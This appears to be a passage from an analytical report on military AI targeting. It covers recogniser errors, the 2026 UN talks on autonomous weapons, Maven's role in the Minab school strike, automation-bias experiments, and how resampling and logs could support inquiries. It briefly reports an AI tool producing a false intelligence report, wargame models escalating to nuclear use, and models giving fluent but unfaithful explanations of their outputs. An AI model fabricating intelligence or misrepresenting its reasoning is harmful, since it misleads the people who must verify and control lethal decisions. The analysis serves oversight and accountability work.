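A recogniser's errors depend on what is in the image. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), gives the example of a system trained to find soldiers with rifles. The system may have learned to detect people holding long, thin objects, and could attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. Its average error rate in tests might be 0.5% even if its error rate on people with crutches were close to 100%. Errors can also change with the location. ARI recounts that Maven's image recogniser, trained on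 pictures from Afghanistan, was of little use in Ukraine until satellites supplied images from there.

Recognition errors are also more likely to repeat than errors from the scatter of shells. If one shell lands 80 metres too far, the next will probably land somewhere else, and an observer can correct the aim. But a hundred drones running the same model may all mistake the same crutch for a rifle, and making the model deterministic would make them more likely to repeat the error.

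A fairer comparison for the recogniser would be the soldier who would otherwise identify the target. A gun's scatter doesn't affect whether its crew chose the right target, and people make mistakes that no stable curve can describe. If a recogniser made fewer mistakes than soldiers in the conditions of a particular campaign, that would be a serious argument for using it. But testers would have to measure both in those conditions and check whether the machine's mistakes fell on one group of people.

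### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. The convention makes decisions by consensus, so any member can block one. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, its expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument but did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

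EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the group's description of these weapons as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. A December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required the combination to be "functionally integrated". The looser wording could cover a network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and the nearest launcher fires. The combination may differ between strikes, so lawyers could not examine every version beforehand. EJIL: Talk! suggests that sensors and analytical software might need Article 36 reviews merely because they could feed into such a network. That reading would cover some of the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

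The agreed text is weaker on predictability than the drafts. In June the chair's draft required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain an autonomous weapon's behaviour to a sufficient degree. None of these terms appears in the final report, according to 한겨레21. Russia, India and Israel had objected that terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

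Türkiye's delegation argued that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan's delegation replied that it was not asking for absolute predictability, but that a system still had to be predictable. Artillery supports Pakistan's position, because the spread of many shots is predictable even though the landing point of each shot is not. A rule could require similar bounds on an autonomous weapon, but someone would have to measure them.

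Delegates also dropped a clause that prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its users could not foresee and limit the effects of an attack as humanitarian law requires. The United States called the clause redundant. Israel argued that the law requires only reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm, based on the information available before an attack. According to a United Nations transcript, another delegation made the milder point that the legal standard is forward-looking but does not require perfect prediction. This is true of any single attack, but a commander who has no idea how often a weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers has little basis for even a reasonable estimate. Austria's delegation said that the clause merely restated existing law and that nobody had objected to it before.

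Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said that the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. His remarks appear in a transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had argued that adequate understanding depends on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. A government that agreed could still interpret the text as requiring all four, but other governments would not have to.

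The dispute over human control was ultimately about word order. The June draft required "human judgment and control", while the final report requires "control and human judgment". Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and that control means being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping an attack. Pakistan and Portugal objected to the new order because it might allow a machine to exercise control. Türkiye stated for the record, in a United Nations transcript, that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control.

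Austria called the report "quite below our expectations", while Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Support for some form of international control was broad. Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject on 29 October.

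The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing law was enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. China and the United Kingdom had asked for a mandate that could win general agreement.

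The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). The requirements for predictability and traceability could return during the drafting, but any one of the 128 states could block them again.

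## Maven and the Minab school strike: human checking at high speed

Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that recommends targets for people to approve. The US military relied on such software, the Maven Smart System, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a primary school in the southern town of Minab.

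### How Maven builds a target list

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. The project's contractors trained image-recognition models to go through the video first. The Maven Smart System, which came later, is a map-based program from Palantir that combines the output of those models with other intelligence. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since.

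An image-recognition model searches satellite pictures or live drone video and draws a yellow box around each potential target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. On the map, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones have blue outlines. Once a user selects a target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, using measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and can watch the result on the same screen.

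Maven depends more on records to identify buildings, because a camera that can find a truck can't establish that a particular building belongs to a naval command. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains that Maven takes such information partly from military databases. Intelligence staff compile a list of thousands of possible targets and another of places not to strike. Specialists match the targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders. Maven shortens at least some of these stages, but Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

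A language model lets analysts ask questions about all this material in ordinary English. It can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. In February the model was Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of its role in Iran differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Defense One calls it an add-on, since much of Maven is older than any language model. Kane and Chaudhry describe a larger role in targeting, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The disagreement matters because the language model is the component most likely to give a different answer on a second run.

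### 86 seconds per target

One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people sharing the work would have about 14 minutes for each. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 by the end of the first month, which is a slower average pace.

| Reviewers on duty at all times | Time per target, first day (1,000 targets) | Time per target, first 30 days (13,000 targets) |
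|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers, and the first-day figures probably understate how much time the reviewers had. Much of the target list existed before the war, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that people would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Ten reviewers splitting 1,000 targets over 48 hours would have had about 29 minutes for each.

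Whether Maven leaves more or less time for thought depends on how a force uses the hours it saves. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with Maven and about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. If Cukor's 3% applied to that older cell, its analysis equalled the full-time work of about 60 people. Twenty people doing only analysis would provide a third of that. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but on these rough figures that would require more people than the corps used in the exercises.

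### The school in the database

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Its building had once been inside the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's finding from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, the watchtowers also came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had its own website and had been online for years.

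The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the military's main target database, still listed the building as part of the base. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. But nobody had connected that tool to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

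According to The Decoder, The New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old. If so, its age was only part of the problem, because a picture from 2019 would already have shown the wall. That is presumably how the analyst spotted the change that year.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence about targets in Iran. Two of CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. American doctrine provides for target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for the school.

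Bloomberg's September investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), drew on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. It found that military records still labelled the site an IRGC facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon set up a wider programme for this work in 2022, with plans to map where civilians were before an attack, and ended it in 2025.

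The missiles struck the school on a Saturday morning, when about 260 pupils were present, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, also lists at least 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. In March, UN and Iranian officials gave a higher toll of 168 or more, and Defense One reported 175.

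The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Yet an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The Pentagon began an investigation in March. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported Congress's demands for the results in July. In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, and no release has come to light since.

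### Whether the software was at fault

In March most sources blamed people. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence mistake on the target list. Bloomberg's later account mostly adds to these reports. In that account, the wrong label came first, then Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and people trusted it. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the evidence. Bloomberg's sources listed AI alongside bad intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts, and the Pentagon has published no findings.

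No public evidence shows that random variation in a model's output caused the strike. The errors that reporters describe would recur on every run. If a database lists a school as an IRGC facility, a program that searches it for IRGC facilities will propose the school as a target every time. The Patriot's clock error at Dhahran was repeatable in the same way.

Variation could still have played some part. For instance, if Claude summarised the file on the site, one summary might have mentioned the age of the imagery and another might have left it out. Nobody outside the government has seen the records that would show whether variation played a part.

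Another incident in the war may have involved a model's output more directly. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false report, produced using AI, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military had begun planning a response. Running the same material through the tool again would have been a useful test, because an analyst would have had good reason to doubt the nuclear parts if they appeared in only some of the answers.

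Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The claim is compatible with Bloomberg's account if it means only that the software did not malfunction, but it is harder to defend if it means that the software did its job well, because a tool for combining intelligence could have been built to warn that an entry was years old.

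*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he too believed a person had made the final call, though this was his own assessment. Bloomberg did not report otherwise. But a person who approves a target relying on a database entry adds little if the entry is wrong, as with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

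### What an inquiry would need from the records

Investigators would start with the database entry for the school as it stood that morning, including the date somebody last checked it. Then they would need to know what Maven did with the entry. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, told Reuters that Central Command would have had a longstanding list of targets in Iran. If the building was already on that list and Maven only displayed it, the strike might well have happened without the software. If Maven proposed the building or moved it up the list, the software contributed more to the strike.

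One test would be to change the building's label from "IRGC facility" to "school" and rerun the system with everything else unchanged. If the building dropped off the list, the old label would be enough to explain the recommendation. If it stayed on, perhaps because it was so close to the base, Maven would have a second fault that correcting the database would not fix.

This test requires the February configuration, which may no longer exist. Central Command and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Pentagon also ordered its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work because of the dispute over Claude's terms of use. Unless someone preserved the old software, the model version and the connected data, investigators would have to rely on saved outputs.

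The claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven needs different evidence. Investigators could use logs to establish whether a warning about old intelligence appeared on the screen, who dismissed it, and how long the target was open. They could also count how many of Maven's recommendations the reviewers rejected. A low number would not prove carelessness, because the recommendations might have been sound. Investigators would have to recheck a sample of the approved targets to count the errors the reviewers had let through.

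### The duty to verify a target

The law of war requires each side to "do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives", in the wording of the Red Cross's study of customary law. The United States never joined the treaty that contains this rule, but the Lieber Institute's *The al-Zawahiri Strike and the Law of Armed Conflict* finds the same duty reflected in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual.

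The dispute is over how much checking was feasible. The school was a fixed building and the attackers chose the day the war began, so it was easier to verify than a missile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which nine people could complete in seven eight-hour days. Even at the pace of the first month, 27 people could have kept up. The Pentagon could surely have found that many people, though perhaps not with the right training. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely find people for targeting jobs as early as 2017, but he still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

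Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes from the use of outdated data that the United States did not take all feasible precautions. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, argues that if a force uses AI to help choose targets, verifying those targets must include making sure that the AI is accurate and reliable. Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. The article's reading is sensible, but at Minab the checks would have had to cover the database too, because testing Maven's image recognition would not have exposed the school's wrong label, and even perfect recognition would not have corrected it.

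A state can breach this duty without any individual having committed a crime. But the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian building. Marta Bo of the Asser Institute writes that a central debate in this area of law is whether a targeting mistake can be a war crime. The same logs could matter to a prosecutor, because an officer who saw a warning and dismissed it would probably be in a worse position than one who never saw it.

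### Using AI to check the intelligence

Central Command responded partly by expanding Maven's role. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes software that now reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more open-source material, and staff must do more to refresh planned targets before a strike.

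Software that flags targets whose use may have changed could help a great deal. Suppose that 1% of 13,000 targets, or 130, have changed use since someone last checked them. If the software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the unchanged targets, analysts receive about 760 warnings, of which 117 are real. They can examine each of those 760 cases far more closely than they could examine each of the 13,000. But the software would miss 13 targets that had changed use, and reviewers might check those less carefully because they weren't flagged.

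The share of errors a check catches depends on whether it uses different information from the original recommendation. Software that reads the same database entry will repeat any error in it. A web search would have found the school's own site, although an enemy who knew about such searches could invent a school online to protect a barracks. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases, so an error it finds may remain there until a person fixes it.

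The change also makes nondeterminism more relevant to targeting than it seems to have been at Minab. If the new checks use a language model, it may flag a building on one run and pass it on the next. Staff could run the check several times and investigate if any run flags the building. A check that notices a problem 70% of the time would miss it three times in a row in about 3% of cases, if its misses are independent. More runs will not help if the model misses the problem because its sources lack the evidence.

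Some critics doubt that adding a check before each strike is enough. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, he argues, a military cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

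### Early Maven in Somalia

The only recent outside attempt to answer that question concerns a much earlier version of Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, compared civilian harm from American operations in Somalia before and after the US military introduced Maven's image recognition there. Shabibi took the date of its introduction at Baledogle Airbase, December 2017, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Harm increased after Maven arrived, and the study found no evidence that the AI had reduced it.

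The second finding is a fair challenge to the claim that AI makes strikes more precise. The first is weaker evidence than the headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, may suggest, because a comparison of two periods also reflects everything else that changed between them. For example, if a force carries out 20 strikes that kill 10 civilians, and then 60 strikes that kill 30, deaths triple but the average strike is no deadlier. The first Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived.

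Shabibi also describes an attack in which Maven's role is clearer. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people then wrongly judged to be a threat.

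To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes it assisted, so they could compare them with other strikes in the same months under the same rules. The Pentagon still keeps even the number of Maven-assisted strikes classified.

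## What human approval is worth when an output cannot be replayed

Approving individual targets, as people probably did at Minab, is only one part of overseeing a military AI system. Before anyone uses the system, an official authorises it for some purpose. During operations, an officer accepts or rejects each output. If something goes wrong, investigators work out what happened. Exact replay matters much more to the investigators than to the official or the officer.

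### Authorising, approving and investigating

An official who authorises a system is approving outputs that do not exist yet, so there is nothing to replay. The official needs to know how often the system fails and in which situations, and testers can measure that by resampling even if no run repeats. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, suggest that commanders ask what the system is for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well its operators understand what it shows them. They are wary of language models sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, drafts courses of action and sends commands to a drone, because operators will use such a tool for tasks that nobody has tested.

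Authorisation can also set how much error a force accepts. In Gaza, Israel used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants, and early reports suggested that reviewers had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think those reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted. If so, the most important human decision was the commanders' choice of confidence level, which they made before reviewers saw any individual name.

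An officer who accepts or rejects an output needs to know whether it is correct. Replay would only produce the same text again, which a saved copy already provides. To check the output, the officer needs independent evidence, such as a new image or a call to the unit on the ground. The officer also needs enough time to use that evidence and the authority to refuse the output.

Even a careful reviewer can't reject a warning that the system failed to give. Long outputs are also hard to approve. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection model that is right about 95% of images but needs up to 30 images to judge one large item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

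$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 78.5\%$$

By the same arithmetic, an officer who approves an operations order containing 30 factual statements, each 95% likely to be right, will usually approve at least one mistake.

Investigators have the most use for exact replay, but they don't need it for every question. They need many runs to find out how likely the output was, or whether a corrected database entry would have changed it, because a replay shows only what happened with one set of random draws.

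### How well people judge a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this question, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Each participant judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers told them the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

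Participants changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to the overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge. But these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on the AI, not how often it misled people. Participants also had a good reason to take advice, because they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5.

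Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the researchers' model predicts that cadets would switch to wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The raw figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right.

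Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. This is encouraging, because evidence of testing is a better reason for trust than the type of adviser. Military education may explain the cadets' results, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the civilians, although the gap between the groups remained when the researchers allowed for this.

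The same study reports frequent algorithm aversion, the rejection of advice that a person should have taken. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of the rounds and civilians in 45%. Only about half of the advice was correct, so these figures would mean both groups rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. But the count appears to include everyone who kept their first answer, even if it already matched the AI's recommendation. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

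Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of an AI targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage, rather than the automation bias that many people fear. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. A reader of *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew that researchers were watching. The participants also faced no real enemy and had no deadline for getting through a list of targets.

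Aversion to automated systems can also kill people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In the Australian study *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 81 trainee officers watched clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those an image recogniser produces, which were either correct or incorrect, and others had none. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on their decisions.

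Trainees made enough mistakes that the labels could have improved their decisions. In one set of clips, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates imply that, in the sharper footage, trainees made the right decision more than 90% of the time when it was a rifle but only about 30% of the time when it was a camera. The researchers had warned trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

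None of these experiments had people review a language model's work. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, but a written plan can be right about the route and wrong about the timing. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that overreliance on language models is harder to measure because their outputs can be partly correct or subjective. The Israeli result on explanations also may not carry over to language models, which produce fluent explanations for almost anything. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that some explanations make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

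### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors stops 14 and approves the other six. If $N$ is the number of recommendations, $e$ the share that are wrong and $c$ the share of errors that the reviewer catches, the number of errors approved is

$$N \times e \times (1-c)$$

| Share of errors caught | Errors stopped | Errors approved |
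|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 |
| 70% | 14 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 |

More errors can get past a human reviewer after a model becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people missed more errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of 1,000 outputs and a reviewer catches 70% of them, so six get through. If an update halves the error rate to 1%, but the reviewer comes to trust the system and catches only 30% of the errors, seven get through.

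Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If this reviewer rejects 5% of the 980 correct ones, the force loses 49 of them to stop 14 wrong ones. That may be acceptable for planned strikes on buildings, but it could be disastrous for warnings of incoming missiles.

A commander can't tell from the experiments which row of the table to use. At West Point, about half of the advice was wrong and participants had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer in service sees mostly correct advice, usually before forming a view. A force could have reviewers record their own judgment before the recommendation appears, though this takes time.

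It could also measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors among the recommendations in an exercise. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 82%. In the example, reviewers would then approve about four to nine errors per 1,000 recommendations.

### Showing the reviewer several runs

If five independent runs recommend three different targets, the officer learns that the model's answer varies between runs and that the case needs a closer look. The table gives the chance that a few runs will disagree when the model has two possible answers.

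| How often the model gives its usual answer | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 80% | 48% | 67% | 89% |
| 60% | 72% | 91% | 99% |

A handful of runs is therefore good at exposing a model that is nearly undecided, but poor at exposing a rare error.

Agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that an output is sound. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compare repeated runs to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, so that the answer is very precise but wrong. When they had AI models play Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Anyone who saw only the unanimous result might have taken it for a sound judgment.

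Suppose ten of the system's 1,000 recommendations are based on a false database entry, as at Minab, and the model gets these wrong on every run. In another 100 cases it has the right data but gives the wrong answer on 10% of runs. It is always right about the other 890. A single run produces about 20 errors, ten of each kind. If the staff run every case five times and set aside those where the answers differ, they will set aside about 41 cases, and almost none of the remaining answers will be wrong by chance. But the ten errors from false data will all remain, because the model gives the same wrong answer on all five runs.

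The extra runs halve the number of errors among the answers that pass. The ten errors that remain also carry a misleading score of "5 of 5 runs agree", and an officer who sees it may check them less carefully. The cadets relied more on an adviser they believed had been tested, and a unanimous score could have a similar effect. None of the experiments above included such a display.

League and Dawson recommend comparing model versions, vendors and instructions to catch errors that every run shares. But they insist that finding a model's bias requires a comparison with something outside the model. For a building, that could be a recent photograph.

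Officers can also abuse multiple runs. If a model recommends a strike in 10% of runs, an officer who wants that recommendation has a 65% chance of getting it at least once in ten attempts. Unless the system keeps the discarded runs, the file will show only the one that recommended the strike.

### An inquiry by resampling

Suppose a planning tool recommended striking a clinic and nobody can replay the run, perhaps because the server was not deterministic. Investigators have the prompt and the model, so they run the prompt 200 times. The tool recommends striking the clinic in three of those runs, or 1.5%.

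With only three recurrences, the true rate could be quite different from the observed one. The usual method gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 4.3%. If the true rate were about 0.3%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more recurrences, and if it were about 4.3%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer.

This shows that the system can produce the recommendation, so investigators don't have to suppose that somebody tampered with the record. Although the count is not evidence about whether the recommendation was correct, it helps investigators judge whether testers should have found the fault. If the rate was 1.5%, 50 runs of this exact case would have had about a 47% chance of missing it.

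Investigators must first decide what counts as a recurrence. The exact wording of a long plan will probably never recur, so it is better to count any plan that recommends a strike on the clinic. Somebody must then decide whether a plan to hit the whole street qualifies.

If the recommendation never came up in 200 runs, the investigators could conclude with 95% confidence that its rate was below about 1.5% under the conditions they recreated, but not that the model never wrote it. An output with a true rate of 0.5% would not appear in 200 runs about 37% of the time. A tool that handles 100,000 requests a day will also produce many one-in-a-thousand outputs, and people investigate the ones that did harm.

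A result of zero might also mean that the reconstruction was wrong. The vendor may have updated the model, or the original prompt may have included a document that has since changed. Investigators could look for such differences. With the weights and the recorded seed, they could also use the method described by Karvonen and colleagues to check whether the recorded text was plausible for that model.

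Resampling can also test causes, though rare outputs make this hard. Suppose the investigators correct an old map label and run the case another 200 times, and the tool never recommends the clinic. The recommendation has then recurred three times with the old label and never with the corrected one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 runs of each version, 15 recurrences against none would be convincing. If the tool had recommended the clinic in 190 of the original runs and five of the corrected ones, 200 runs of each would have been plenty.

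### What a useful record contains

Each of these methods depends on what the system saved at the time.

| Item in the record | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Model version | To run the same model, or to ask the vendor for it |
| Full prompt, including instructions hidden from the user | To recreate the request exactly |
| Retrieved documents, as they stood at that moment | To see whether the sources were wrong or out of date |
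| Results from databases and other tools | To separate their errors from the model's |
| Sampler state, including temperature and seed | To repeat the random draws |
| Software and hardware | To repeat the arithmetic |
| Output, including discarded runs | To prove what the system wrote and how often somebody asked |
| What the person saw and did, with times | To judge whether the approval was reasonable |

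The hidden instructions are easy to overlook. In a game that League and Dawson ran between two nuclear-armed states, the AI players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to resolve a border dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times, so this is weak evidence about why models escalate, but it suggests that one line of instructions can matter a great deal.

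League and Dawson suggest storing the weights locally to keep the model version fixed, which prevents unannounced updates but gives up access to the newest models. Saving text prompts takes little space. A prompt of 50,000 words occupies roughly 300 kilobytes, so a million such records would take about 300 gigabytes. Saved imagery and video would need far more. The records would also contain sensitive intelligence and need protection.

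The last row of the table covers how the approver understood the output, which no rerun can recover. Probasco and colleagues retell the story of King Croesus, whom an oracle told that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked the Persians. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. An exact copy of the oracle's words would not show how Croesus had understood them. For an AI output, screen logs, which an inquiry into Minab would also need, could show part of the approver's understanding, and a short written reason for the approval would show more.

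### Why asking the model is not a replay

If investigators reopened the old conversation and asked the model why it recommended the clinic, the reply would be a new output. The model would generate a likely explanation from the saved text, without a record of the calculations that produced the recommendation. If the tool had used a document that the conversation left out, the explanation would leave it out too.

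Investigators can test a model's later explanation of its recommendation by replacing the recommendation in the saved text with one the model never made, then asking the model to explain the substitute. If it justifies the substitute just as fluently, its explanation of the real recommendation is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

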